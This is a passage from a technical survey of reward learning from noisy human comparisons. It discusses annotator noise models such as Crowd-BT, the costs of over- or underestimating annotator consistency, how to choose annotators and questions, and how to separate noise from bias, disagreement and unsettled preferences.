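An annotator with η = 1 follows the usual choice model with β = 1. One with η = 0.5 guesses at random, and one with η = 0 reverses every preference. Substituting η = 1 − λ/2 gives the earlier lapse model with β = 1. In Crowd-BT, therefore, annotators differ in how often they are careless or mistaken about the task, but not in how well they judge close calls.

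The algorithm keeps a normal distribution for each item's reward and a beta distribution, a standard distribution for unknown probabilities, for each η. At every step, it considers all combinations of two items and an annotator, and picks the one with the highest expected value of

KL(s_i) + KL(s_j) + γ KL(η_k).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the answer would change each belief. The weight γ sets how much learning about the annotator counts toward the score. With γ = 0, the score counts only what the algorithm would learn about the items, after averaging over η, much as the marginal rule does. With γ = 1, the score is ordinary information gain, as in the joint rule.

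Crowd-BT can learn about an annotator from pairs whose order it has already inferred with confidence, so it doesn't need a separate set of anchors. Suppose the prior on η is Beta(10, 1), which has a mean of 0.91. If the order of a pair is already certain, a correct answer raises the mean to 0.92 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.83. If the two items are estimated to be equally good, neither answer changes the mean.

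The belief about η also controls how much each answer changes the ranking. When two items have the same estimated reward and the annotator chooses one, its estimate rises by its variance times a multiplier, which is the mean of η minus 0.5. The multiplier is 0.41 under the starting belief and zero if the annotator seems to be guessing.

Chen and colleagues recommend γ = 5 for small budgets and γ = 10 for larger ones. They also suggest starting high and halving γ after each quarter of the budget. This schedule makes sense as a low-computation substitute for look-ahead, because information about an annotator is worth more when many questions remain. The recommended values are high compared with the vision results, in which even equal weight on the slope was too much, but Crowd-BT also uses η to decide whom to ask, while a vision experiment has only one observer.

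In one simulation, the annotators' true η averaged 0.67, so the starting belief was much too optimistic. With γ = 0, accuracy (the share of item pairs in the right order) rose quickly and then fell, because the algorithm kept giving questions to bad annotators. With γ = 30, accuracy rose slowly because the algorithm used its early questions to test annotators. With γ = 5, the algorithm did much better than random selection.

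The best γ depended on annotator quality. When the true η averaged 0.67, raising γ from 0 to 5 increased average accuracy over the session from 73% to 77%. When η averaged 0.91, the same change lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 83.7%.

A few anchors mattered far more when most annotators were reversed. In a test without active selection, 100 simulated annotators with an average η of 0.33 gave 4,000 answers about 100 items. Crowd-BT ordered only 11% of pairs correctly when every annotator was initially treated as perfect, because it reproduced the majority's reversed ranking. Starting from each annotator's accuracy on five gold pairs raised this to 90%. Five answers give a poor estimate of one person's η, but five from each of 100 people were enough to show which way round the ranking should go.

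### Crowd-BT on real comparisons

Chen and colleagues then asked 624 crowdworkers which of two passages was harder to read. The workers made 12,728 comparisons between 491 documents whose reading levels, from 1 to 12, were already known. The table shows how many comparisons each method needed to reach a given share of the best accuracy, which was 68.4% of document pairs ordered correctly.

| Share of best accuracy | γ = 0 | γ = 5 | γ = 20 | Random selection |
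|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 450 | 850 | 2,150 |
| 95% | 700 | 850 | 2,450 | 5,350 |
| 98% | 1,850 | 1,400 | 3,650 | 7,250 |

Active selection needed far fewer comparisons than random selection, but most of this reduction came without deliberately trying to learn about the annotators. Setting γ to 5 instead of 0 reduced the number of comparisons by about a quarter at the highest accuracy target, but increased it at the lower targets.

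This result is consistent with the look-ahead calculation. Chen and colleagues allowed each worker at most 40 comparisons, and the average was about 20, so few comparisons remained that could benefit from calibration. The workers were also fairly reliable, and about half of them were perfect by the model's estimate.

Modelling the workers' noise also made only a small difference when the researchers used all the comparisons. At their best settings, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model ordered 68.2% of document pairs correctly, compared with 68.6% for a model with a separate noise scale for each worker (much like β) and 69.8% for Crowd-BT.

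### Too high or too low

Crowd-BT initially assumed that annotators were more reliable than they were, so it gave bad answers too much weight. Ghosal and colleagues tested this kind of mistake directly by comparing a fitted β with an assumed one. They used a 10-by-10 grid of coloured squares, with an unknown reward for each of four colours. Simulated people gave information by comparing two routes, demonstrating a route, or stopping a robot partway along one.

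To fit β, the learner gave each person four artificial rewards and collected five answers per reward. It then used the fitted value to learn a new reward from five more answers. Ghosal and colleagues compared this with assuming β = 1 and with knowing the true β. They measured how much reward an agent would lose by acting on what the learner had inferred.

Overestimating β was much worse than underestimating it. When people were much noisier than the default of β = 1 implies, fitting β gave significantly better results than the default and did about as well as using the true value, but the default did little harm when people were more consistent than it implies.

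Three short proofs explain why:

- If a person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains a best fit for any assumed β, however low.
- A higher assumed β makes the learner more confident in its conclusions.
- When a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

The pair with a gap of 2 shows the size of the asymmetry. If the learner assumes β = 3 and the true value is 0.3, the annotator picks the worse option 35% of the time, which leaves the learner 99.8% sure that the worse option is better. If the learner assumes 0.3 and the true value is 3, one answer usually leaves it 65% sure of the correct ranking, and ten matching answers bring it to 99.8%. The overestimate worsens the learner's predictions of the annotator's answers by 2.1 bits per answer, and the underestimate worsens them by 0.6.

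Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a learner without a good estimate of β should err on the low side. In their experiments, when β was set too low, the resulting behaviour was about as good, but the estimated reward values were less accurate. Their advice therefore suits a learner that only has to decide how to act, but a low guess isn't safe for one that needs the size of the reward, for example to weigh it against a cost.

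### People who are biased as well as noisy

Real people may also make systematic mistakes, which no value of β describes exactly. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who neglected later rewards, people who focused on the most intense moments, and people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen next. When these simulated people gave demonstrations, fitting β improved the results for the first two groups but not the third.

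In one test, the simulated people neglected later rewards and focused on intense moments. The agent lost 37% of the achievable improvement over random behaviour when the learner assumed β = 1, 11% when it fitted β, and 5% when it knew the exact biases. Fitting β can therefore reduce the harm from a bias even when the learner's model doesn't describe the bias correctly.

Fitting β failed when all the candidate rewards explained the biased behaviour about equally well. More calibration wouldn't help in that case, because the answers no longer show which reward is right. The benefit also depended on the kind of feedback. For people who neglected later rewards, fitting β substantially improved learning from comparisons when the bias was mild enough to recover the reward, but it hardly improved learning from people stopping the robot.

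### Choosing the question or interpreting the answer

Ghosal and colleagues also separated the two uses of β. An active learner chose among demonstrations, comparisons and stops. It used either the correct β or a default to select questions, and either value to interpret the answers, giving four combinations.

In the first test, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons, and the default was 1 for all three. Using the correct values to select questions made a large difference because it led the learner to ask for comparisons. Using the default to interpret the answers mattered less because the default was below the true β for comparisons.

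In the second test, the default was 10, and the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. The default learner still asked mainly for demonstrations, which were the most reliable kind of feedback here. Correct interpretation now mattered more, because the default made the learner far too confident in the answers. When the default was too high for every kind of feedback and comparisons were the most reliable, both uses mattered.

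These results show that guessing low is not always safe. An underestimate is fairly harmless when the learner interprets an answer, but it can do serious damage if it makes the learner avoid its best source of information.

The most useful kind of question also depended on the level of β when every kind had the same β. Demonstrations gave the most information at high β, because a person picks from every possible route. At low β, much of that choice is random, and many of the routes reveal little about the reward. A comparison can leave out those routes and offer only two that would distinguish between plausible rewards.

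All these tests concern the choice between kinds of feedback, so they don't show how much the learner would gain by using the right β to choose among comparisons.

### The study with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues then repeated the experiment with seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. The demonstrations were deliberately hard, because the marker moved six times a second and kept sliding if the person didn't steer. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how long each route spent on every colour.

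The researchers tested each reward in turn, using a person's answers to the other four rewards to fit β. This gave 35 tests.

| Feedback | Benefit of fitting β | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Yes | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | Not significant | 0.34 |
| Active choice between the two | Yes | 0.0001 |

The active learner gained the most, which fits the simulations. The benefit probably came largely from learning that people's comparisons were more reliable than their demonstrations. For comparisons alone, people made nearly the best possible choices, so assuming β = 1 did little harm.

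The p-values may overstate the evidence because each person contributed five of the 35 tests, and results from the same person are unlikely to be independent. Participants also judged by a reward they were given, with its values on the screen, which is easier than deciding which of two chatbot answers they prefer.

The comparison with the default also does not account for the extra questions used for calibration. The fitted learner had 20 answers for estimating β and five for learning the reward, while the default learner had only the same five. For a session of 25 comparisons, the square-root rule would give about six calibration questions. A fairer test would give both learners 25 questions and let the default learner use all of them to learn the reward. Calibration would look better if the learner could reuse the fitted β for many later rewards.

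### Active selection on crowd-sourced labels

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* showed, in the crowd-sourced test mentioned earlier, that active selection doesn't always help with real labels. The paper compared five ways of representing uncertainty in a neural network reward model. Each learner used 60 questions about clips from 12 simulated control tasks, with the questions chosen either at random or by expected information gain with a single β for all labels.

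With simulated labels, active selection clearly beat random selection for three of the five methods. The paper's own method improved only slightly (p = 0.077), and another did no better than random. According to the paper's implementation details, the simulated annotator had β = 7 and roughly 5–15% of its labels were wrong. But another passage describes the annotator as always choosing the clip with the higher reward.

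With the crowdworkers' labels on the same 12 tasks, none of the five methods gained from active selection, and all predicted the held-out labels poorly. The paper suggests that the workers had different preferences, but unequal noise is another possible cause. Even if the fitted rewards absorb the workers' average β, the learner gives a careless worker's label the same weight as a careful one's. The reward models may also have fitted too badly for their uncertainty to help choose the next question.

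Active selection can still help when labels are crowd-sourced. On the reading-level data, Crowd-BT needed about a fifth as many comparisons as random selection to reach 90% of the best accuracy, even with γ = 0. But it estimated each worker's reliability, its workers judged something fairly objective, and it used a simple score for each document instead of a neural network. Any of these differences could explain why active selection helped here. To isolate the effect of noise, researchers could run the same active learner on the same crowd labels, once with a shared β and once with a separate estimate for each worker, and compare both with random selection.

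## How noise estimates change the choice of annotator

A learner with several annotators has to decide whom to ask as well as what to ask. On some comparisons, a noisier annotator's answer is more informative than the most consistent annotator's.

### What one answer is worth

For a given pair, the feature differences δ are the same whoever answers. The Fisher information about θ, β²p(1 − p)δδᵀ, therefore differs between annotators only in the factor

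β²p(1 − p), where p = σ(βΔ).

With x = βΔ, the factor β²p(1 − p) equals x²p(1 − p)/Δ². For a fixed gap Δ, it is proportional to the information about log β and peaks at βΔ ≈ 2.4, so the most informative annotator for a pair is one who ranks it correctly about 92% of the time.

| Annotator | Gap near 0 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben (β = 0.5) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.026 |
| Carla (β = 1) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.018 |
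| Ana (β = 2) | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.001 |
| β = 2.4 | 1.44 | 0.44 | 0.0004 |
| β = 10 | 25 | 0.005 | almost 0 |

On near-ties, the most consistent annotator is always the best choice. At a gap of 1, the information rises until β = 2.4 and then falls sharply. At a gap of 4, Ben is the best of the five annotators.

A near-perfect annotator reveals which item is better but not by how much. Someone with β = 10 picks the better item 99.995% of the time when the gap is 1, and practically always when it is 3, so the answers look the same. Carla picks it 73% of the time at a gap of 1 and 95% at a gap of 3, so how often she makes mistakes shows how large the gap is.

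The next table gives the expected information gain from one answer in two situations. In the middle column, the gap is known to be 1, but the better item is unknown. In the last column, the better item is known, but the gap could be either 1 or 3.

| Annotator | Bits about the order | Bits about the size |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Carla | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Ana | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| β = 10 | 1.00 | 0.00002 |

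A learner that only has to pick the better of two answers needs to know just their order, and it should ask the most consistent annotator available. It also needs to know how much better one answer is when it has to weigh the improvement against a cost.

An annotator's noise can help the learner only if the error rate depends on the gap in reward between the two options. Dan judges as well as Ana but guesses at random on a fifth of the questions. He is never more informative than she is, because the learner could reproduce his answers by replacing a random fifth of hers with coin flips. The learner can't reproduce Ben's answers this way, because his error rate changes with the gap. To benefit from this kind of noise, the learner also has to know β.

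Even then, a careful annotator can often provide the same information. The information in an answer depends only on the product βδ, so Ana's answer about a pair with feature differences a quarter as large is exactly as informative as Ben's answer about the original pair. Noisier annotators are therefore most useful when the learner can't find or construct pairs with small enough feature differences.

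Price can also change the choice. Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* that one annotator may charge more than another for the same work. If the goal is to get the most information per unit of money, Ana is worth paying up to 16 times Ben's fee on a near-tie and up to 7 times his fee at a gap of 1, but only up to a twentieth of his fee at a gap of 4.

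### Choosing the annotator for a random pair

Barnett and colleagues turn this into a rule for choosing among annotators with known β values. At each step, the learner draws a random pair. For each annotator, it computes the expected error in its belief about θ after that annotator answers, averaging over the weights it considers possible and over both answers. It asks the annotator whose answer would give the lowest expected error, updates its belief, and stops when the belief's entropy falls below a threshold.

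One measure of error is mean squared error, the average squared distance between the true weights and weights drawn from the belief. The other is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability density that the belief assigns to the true weights. The expected log loss equals the belief's expected entropy after the answer, so minimising it is the same as maximising expected information gain.

They also prove that the belief converges to the true weights as the number of random questions grows without limit, provided every β is positive and finite. On average, each answer adds positive evidence for the true weights over any alternative. This evidence would be zero for someone who guesses, and also for a perfect annotator whenever the alternative weights rank the pair correctly. The theorem gives no convergence rate and requires the correct β.

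In the simulations, 21 annotators with β values from 0 to 4 compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they were vegan-friendly. Over 100 questions, repeated with 100 sets of true weights, the rule beat always asking the most consistent annotator, always asking one with β = 1, and choosing at random. It first chose consistent annotators, whose answers quickly showed which features were good or bad, then chose noisier ones to learn the sizes of the weights.

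The scale of the rewards favoured this result. The weights ran from −10 to 10 and two of the features from 1 to 10, which gives a root-mean-square reward gap of about 30. At that gap, even an annotator with β = 0.2 is right 99.8% of the time. The questions were also random, so the learner couldn't choose comparisons with small reward gaps.

Chatbot comparisons are usually much harder. According to *Active teacher selection for reward learning*, annotators and researchers in three language-model projects disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard and everyone equally consistent, these rates would imply βΔ between 1.1 and 1.9. Both values are below the peak at 2.4, so a more consistent annotator would be more informative on a typical pair.

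### When to ask at all

Freedman and colleagues also let the learner decide whether to ask an annotator at all. In their hidden utility bandit, the learner chooses at each step between pulling one of several arms and paying an annotator to compare a random pair of items. Each arm returns items with fixed but unknown probabilities. The learner sees the item and receives its reward, but doesn't see how large that reward is. It aims to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less.

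The learner keeps a belief about the rewards and the arms, and plans by building a tree of possible actions and observations. It estimates the value of each branch by simulating what might follow. The paper describes Barnett and colleagues' rule as a version of this planning that looks only one step ahead.

In the main experiment, a recommender suggests conferences to a student who wants relevant papers. The arms are three conferences with different mixtures of application, benchmark and theory papers, and the annotators are three professors with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. Asking a professor carries no penalty, but it uses up a day on which the student could have read a paper.

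Across 20 versions of this task, the planner earned more discounted reward than schedules that explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then committed to one conference. It also learned the relevance scores more accurately. When the planner could decide when to ask but was assigned a professor at random, it usually failed to find the best conference.

The paper argues that the professor with β = 0.01 can be more informative than the one with β = 50, because the noisier professor's mistakes reveal the size of a gap. This is true per answer, but it has little practical effect here. At a gap of 3, the noisier professor is right 50.7% of the time, and estimating the gap with a standard error of 1 would take about 40,000 answers, while the experiment lasted 1,000 steps. Choosing a specific professor therefore probably helped mostly by avoiding the two who were close to guessing. The fixed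 schedules relied on the professor with β = 0.01, which made them weak baselines.

The paper's vaccine trial shows that asking can lose more reward than it gains. A policy that gave out vaccines at random and never ran a test received slightly more reward on average than the planner, probably because it avoided the reward penalty for testing. But it never identified the best vaccine.

### Choosing the pair and the annotator together

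The dual active learning method of Liu and colleagues chooses the comparison and the annotator at the same time. It treats each annotator's β on each topic as known and works as follows:

1. Collect a small initial set of answers and fit θ.
2. Add up the Fisher information from all the questions so far in a matrix H, using the current estimate of θ.
3. For every combination of a pair and an annotator, compute the determinant of H + β²p(1 − p)δδᵀ.
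4. Ask the combination with the largest determinant, refit θ, and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

A standard identity avoids computing a new determinant for every candidate. The determinant grows by a factor of 1 + s, where

s = β²p(1 − p) · δᵀH⁻¹δ.

The term δᵀH⁻¹δ is approximately the variance of the estimated reward gap, so it favours pairs whose gap is uncertain. It is the same for every annotator, so the choice of annotator for a given pair depends only on β²p(1 − p).

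Liu and colleagues prove that the most consistent annotator is not necessarily the most informative. They conclude that people from other fields can provide valuable insights on legal questions, alongside lawyers. The theorem gives this conclusion only limited support, because their model assumes that everyone shares the same reward function, so a non-lawyer differs from a lawyer only in noise, not in knowledge. The non-lawyer's answer is more informative only on pairs so easy that a lawyer would almost never get them wrong.

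Another theorem shows that, as the number of answers grows, the method reaches the largest possible determinant, so choosing only the pair or only the annotator can't produce a larger one.

The simulation had 10,000 candidate pairs, 20 annotators, five topics and a budget of 1,000 answers, with each β drawn between 0 and 2. The table also shows results from PRISM, where the learned reward model picked the best of two to four responses to each prompt. The score is the average rating people had given the chosen responses.

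| What the learner chooses | Error in the simulation | Score on PRISM (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Pair and annotator | 1.25 | 69.74 |
| Pair only | 1.48 | 68.45 |
| Annotator only | 2.16 | 69.33 |
| Neither (random) | 3.30 | 68.71 |

Choosing both gave the lowest error, but that error is still large. The paper defines it as the average distance between the estimated and true weights. All five true weights have a magnitude of 0.5, so setting every estimate to zero would give an error of 1.12.

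The simulation also doesn't test whether noisier annotators are worth asking. Its reward gaps average about 0.25 and are nearly always below 1.2, and at gaps that small, the annotator with the highest β is the best choice. The paper includes no comparison with always asking that annotator. It finds that a wider range of β values improves results, but this doesn't show that noisier annotators help, because the wider ranges also contained more consistent annotators.

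### β estimated first, then held fixed

For the PRISM test, the researchers held their estimates of β fixed while the method selected 5,000 answers. A full count of the data used would also include the comparisons used to estimate β. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) similarly excludes the known-answer questions it uses to assess labellers from its fixed labelling budget.

On PRISM, choosing both the pair and the annotator was about one point better than random selection with batches of 50 questions, and half a point better with batches of 100. Choosing only the pair did worse than random selection at both batch sizes. These results suggest that a good choice of pair may depend on a good choice of annotator, but the differences are small on a 100-point scale.

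Holding β fixed also means the learner can't correct a bad estimate. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of bad estimates by adding a random amount between 0 and a maximum of 1, 2 or 3 to each β in the selection formula. The method's performance remained stable, but all the errors were positive, so no annotator looked less consistent than they were.

### Annotators dropped too soon

Underestimating an annotator's β is more dangerous than overestimating it when the learner keeps updating β. The learner asks more questions of an annotator whose β it overestimates, and the new answers correct the estimate. But it may stop asking an annotator whose β it underestimates, so that estimate stays wrong.

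Suppose each annotator begins with five anchors that have a gap of 1. Ana has an 11% chance of getting three or fewer right. If she gets exactly three right, her estimated β is 0.41 rather than the true 2, so she looks slightly noisier than Ben. In a group of ten annotators like Ana, there is a 69% chance that at least one gets three or fewer right.

With a typical β of 1 and τ = 0.5, shrinkage reduces the damage by raising Ana's estimate from 0.41 to 0.89. But a learner that always asks the annotator with the highest estimate will still pass her over if anyone else's is higher.

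*An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability* (Zhao, Zhang and Sukthankar, 2014) compares three ways to choose among workers who sort items into two categories. The first always asks the worker with the highest estimated ability. The second picks workers with probability proportional to their estimated ability. The third, ε-greedy, usually picks the worker with the highest estimate but with probability ε picks one at random.

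With 50 simulated workers of varied ability, the proportional rule and ε-greedy with ε = 0.5 both ranked the workers better than always asking the worker estimated to be best. When real workers judged whether smiles in photographs were genuine, ε-greedy was about as accurate as always asking the worker estimated to be best, and the proportional rule was unstable.

Premature exclusion therefore did little visible harm to the final labels. One reason may be that every item began with labels from two random workers, which gave each worker an average of 40 answers in that simulation and 16 in the photograph test. Zhao and colleagues also argue that when replacements are plentiful, there is little point in ranking poor workers precisely. This is reasonable for a large crowd, but dropping the only annotator who understands a specialised topic would do much more harm.

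### Optimism and repeated testing

A learner can avoid dropping people too soon by being optimistic about anyone it has hardly tested. The IEThresh method does this by scoring each worker with the upper end of a confidence interval, as *Bandit-Based Task Assignment for Heterogeneous Crowdsourcing* (2015) describes:

upper limit = m + t · s/√n.

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of a worker's past scores, n is the number of scores, and t is a value from Student's t-distribution that makes the interval wider when n is small. IEThresh gives a worker 1 for agreeing with the majority and 0 otherwise, but a reward learner could use anchors instead. Ana's upper limit is 1.28 after three correct answers out of five, and Carla's is 0.82 after 73 out of 100, so the learner would test Ana again.

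The formula can still drop an annotator too soon, because one who gets the first two anchors wrong has a standard deviation of zero and therefore an upper limit of zero. With a gap of 1, this happens to 7% of annotators like Carla. A Bayesian interval for β would avoid the problem because it stays wide after two answers.

Methods that use noise estimates to choose annotators usually look for one best annotator. *A Robust UCB Scheme for Active Learning in Regression from Strategic Crowds* (2016), for instance, measures its loss against always asking the least noisy annotator. That standard suits its task, in which annotators estimate numbers, but the best annotator for a comparison depends on the difference in reward between the two options.

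In reward learning, the learner should therefore be optimistic about the value of an answer, not about β. Suppose Ana's β could plausibly be anything from 0.4 to 5 and the gap is 1. At the upper limit of 5, her answer would have a value of 0.17. The highest value in the range is 0.44, at β = 2.4, so the learner should use 0.44. Once she has answered, the learner should still interpret her choice with a cautious β.

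Periodic calibration is simpler. The learner reserves some questions for everyone, including people it has stopped asking. If it reserves 10% of 1,000 questions and has ten annotators, each gets ten more anchors. Ana should get about nine of them right, which would raise her estimate from 0.41 to about 1.4. Periodic calibration can also detect people who improve, but it uses as many questions on obvious guessers as on promising annotators, while optimism concentrates them on people who might prove useful.

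A learner can also test new annotators alongside trusted ones. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025) describes an earlier scheme by Welinder and colleagues that collects labels from both approved and unknown experts until it reaches a confidence or cost limit. It then approves some of the unknown experts based on the estimated quality of their labels. The unknown experts don't have to pass a separate test first, but their labels cost money even if they prove useless.

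### Selection as a sequence of decisions

In principle, a learner could calculate the exact value of retesting. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Jiao and Lin, 2016) treats the whole session as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. The state is everything the learner believes about the items and workers. Each action sends one pair to one worker and is scored by the resulting increase in the expected share of pairs that the learner ranks correctly.

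The best policy is found by working backwards from the last question, so the value of testing a worker includes the better choices the test allows later. But the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of questions, and the exact policy could be computed only for up to four items.

One practical method looks one step ahead and picks the pair and worker with the largest expected gain. It uses Crowd-BT's model, in which workers sometimes report the reverse of their true preference. Under this model, the more reliable of two mostly honest workers is always more informative, because the learner could simulate the less reliable worker's answers by randomly reversing some of the more reliable worker's.

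Each worker starts with an optimistic Beta(4, 1) belief, which has a mean reliability of 80%. If a worker makes a mistake on a pair whose order is already certain, the mean falls to 67%, and the method ranks an untested worker higher for the same pair. Four correct answers on such pairs would bring the mean back to 80%, but the worker may not get the chance to give them. Because the method looks only one step ahead, it assigns no value to retesting and doesn't fully solve premature exclusion.

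In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the method ranked items more accurately than random selection or Crowd-BT, especially with few questions. More reliable workers received more questions, and starting from a Beta(4, 1) prior on reliability worked almost as well as starting from the true distribution. With 100 items and 50 workers, Crowd-BT did worse than random selection. Chen and colleagues set Crowd-BT's weight on learning about workers to γ = 1, while its developers recommend 5 or 10, so part of the difference may come from this setting.

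They also tested both methods on 7,898 comparisons by 217 workers from the reading-difficulty data. Their method was again more accurate when there were few comparisons, and Crowd-BT reached similar accuracy as more were added.

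## Telling noise apart from disagreement, bias and drift

A low estimate of β doesn't always mean that an annotator is noisy. The estimate falls when the reward model fails to predict the annotator's answers, and this can happen for several reasons. The annotator may be careless, tired or biased towards long answers, or may consistently want something the model doesn't capture. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, fitting β partly compensated for biases that the learner's model left out.

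The cause of an annotator's errors matters because more answers can average out random errors but not bias. Asking a biased annotator more questions only makes the learner more confident in the wrong reward.

### Combining the three kinds of question

Suppose five annotators each pick the answer favoured by the shared reward on 73% of ordinary pairs, all of which have a reward gap of 1. From these answers alone, a learner would estimate β = 1 for all five. The table shows how they would do on calibration questions if each annotator's misses had a single, different cause. The anchors are as hard as the ordinary pairs, and the easy questions have a gap of 6.

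| Cause | Repeat agreement | Anchor accuracy | Easy-question accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprecise judgement (β = 1) | 61% | 73% | over 99% |
| Carelessness (guesses on 54% of questions) | 61% | 73% | 73% |
| Different values or a stable bias | about 100% | 73% | about 100% |
| No settled preference on 54% of pairs | 73% | 73% | about 100% |
| Fatigue (guesses for the last 54% of the session) | 73% soon after, 50% from early to late | 100% early, 50% late | 100% early, 50% late |

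Anchor accuracy alone can't separate the first four causes. Comparing it with repeat agreement helps, because for an annotator who picks the right answer with probability p,

p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (2p − 1)(1 − p),

which is never negative when p is at least 0.5. Someone who is careless, imprecise or undecided still leans the right way, or neither way, on every pair. Their repeat agreement therefore can't exceed their accuracy on the same pairs, apart from chance. If it does, the annotator probably leans the wrong way on some pairs, unless they are copying remembered answers or the answer key is wrong.

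For example, an annotator named Greta agrees with herself on 92% of repeated anchors but gets only 68% of them right, and she answers 99% of easy questions correctly. With 50 repeated anchors, the 24-point difference is about three standard errors. If every anchor has a reward gap of 1, her accuracy gives β = 0.75 and her repeat agreement gives β = 3.1. Her accuracy and agreement both fit someone who judges carefully but tends to disagree with the answer key on about 30% of anchors.

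These results don't show why she leans that way. If she mostly misses anchors whose better answer is shorter, she may be biased towards length, or she may value detail or think the instructions ask for it. The developer could clarify the instructions and repeat those anchors. If her answers change, she had probably misunderstood them. If they don't, a bias and a difference in values both remain possible.

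Hugo agrees with himself on 53% of repeats with a gap of 0.5 and 79% with a gap of 2. He correctly answers 88% of anchors with a gap of 2 and almost every easy question. Ordinary noise with β = 1 predicts all these results. But if Hugo had no preference on the hard pairs, his agreement there would be 50% instead of 53%, a difference as hard to detect as the one between Ben and a random guesser. Repeats alone also can't show whether those pairs are close or contain a large difference that Hugo overlooks.

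An annotator who reverses the instructions, like Finn, is easier to recognise, because their accuracy falls below 50% even on easy questions. But ordinary comparisons alone can't show which annotators are reversed, and *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) warns that a system trained on the wrong version of the reward would pursue the opposite goal.

### When annotators disagree with each other

Suppose many people compare the same two answers and split 50–50. Everyone may be choosing noisily, half may firmly prefer one answer and half the other, or nobody may have a preference and everyone is guessing because the form requires a choice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that forced choices from unidentified annotators reveal only the split, so they can't distinguish these cases however many people answer.

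Repeats reveal how much of the disagreement is stable. Code the two choices as +1 and −1, and let τ be the variance between people in their average answer. If errors on repeats are independent, then

(disagreement between two people) − (disagreement with oneself) = τ/2.

If 70% of annotators choose one answer and 30% the other, two annotators picked at random disagree 42% of the time. If annotators change their own answers on 20% of repeats, the remaining 22 points, just over half of the disagreement, come from stable differences between annotators. Letting annotators abstain shows how often they have no preference.

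Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data, with up to 64 repeats of each question. Their worst-case bound requires about 9,000 repeats of a single pair to guarantee the right diagnosis with 95% confidence in cases like their simulated ones. A real learner would have to pool answers from many pairs. Stable disagreement can also come from different readings of the instructions, so a large τ doesn't prove that people have different values.

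A more elaborate statistical model doesn't avoid the need for calibration questions. Hess and Rose argue in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that a choice model with separate random terms for scale and taste may fit better, but only because it allows more flexible distributions. They expect separation to be possible when a second kind of measurement also depends on the noise level, and an anchor provides such a measurement.

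*NUTMEG* (2025) uses annotators' subgroups to remove noise while keeping systematic disagreement. This would help if Greta's whole group shared her view, but it could treat a purely personal preference as error.

### Answers without a preference behind them

The choice model also assumes that the annotator has a preference to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is often false, especially for questions about values. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion and often form preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They propose four measures of consistency.

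| Measure | What the researcher changes | What low consistency suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The time of asking | No real preference |
| Framing | The wording, but not the meaning | A preference formed on the spot |
| Order | Which answer comes first | Too little effort, or a failure to do the task properly |
| Cross-item | The item, within the same area of values | No coherent position, or a real but unsettled one |

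Each of the first three measures is the share of items on which the annotator gives the same answer under both conditions. The fourth is the correlation between an annotator's responses to related items. None of the four can detect an annotator who consistently applies the wrong criterion.

To see what causes inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where a person had given the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart on two occasions. They attributed 25 cases to the person having no preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to confusion about the task, and one to a real but unsettled view. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

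These counts are weak evidence about causes. The researchers classified each case by judging whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the exchange. A careless click could also explain some of the changes. The researchers reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, but passing a check doesn't rule out occasional lapses.

The clearest evidence of framing effects comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. In 281 cases, one person rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, and the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of those cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to an equivalent request.

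The less consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence against treating inconsistency as symmetric noise. However, random ratings on this scale average 50, so carelessness alone would lower the average if most prompts deserved scores above 50. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve a reward model.

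### Close calls and hidden differences

Even an annotator with firm preferences may answer at random because a difference is hard to see. In Xing's attention-limited model, the log odds of choosing one answer over the other are

η + βΔ,

where both η and β can vary from question to question. Here β measures how well the annotator notices the difference in reward, and η is a pull towards one answer for other reasons, such as its format or position. A 50–50 split can therefore mean that Δ is near zero or that β is.

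Differences in β between pairs reversed the order of A and B in the earlier example with three items. Xing also derives a limit on any method for deciding which answer is better. Suppose the reward gap is either +δ or −δ, and β is known. To keep the probability of choosing the wrong sign below α, the number of independent answers must be at least

4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²).

With a gap of 2, β = 0.05 and an allowed error of 5%, the minimum is 324 answers. A simple majority vote would need about 1,100, compared with three if β were 1. If β is zero, no number of answers is enough. By a more general theorem that covers learners that choose their questions adaptively, total information limits what they can learn, rather than the number of labels. An active learner can look for questions on which people notice more, but it can't get information from differences that nobody notices.

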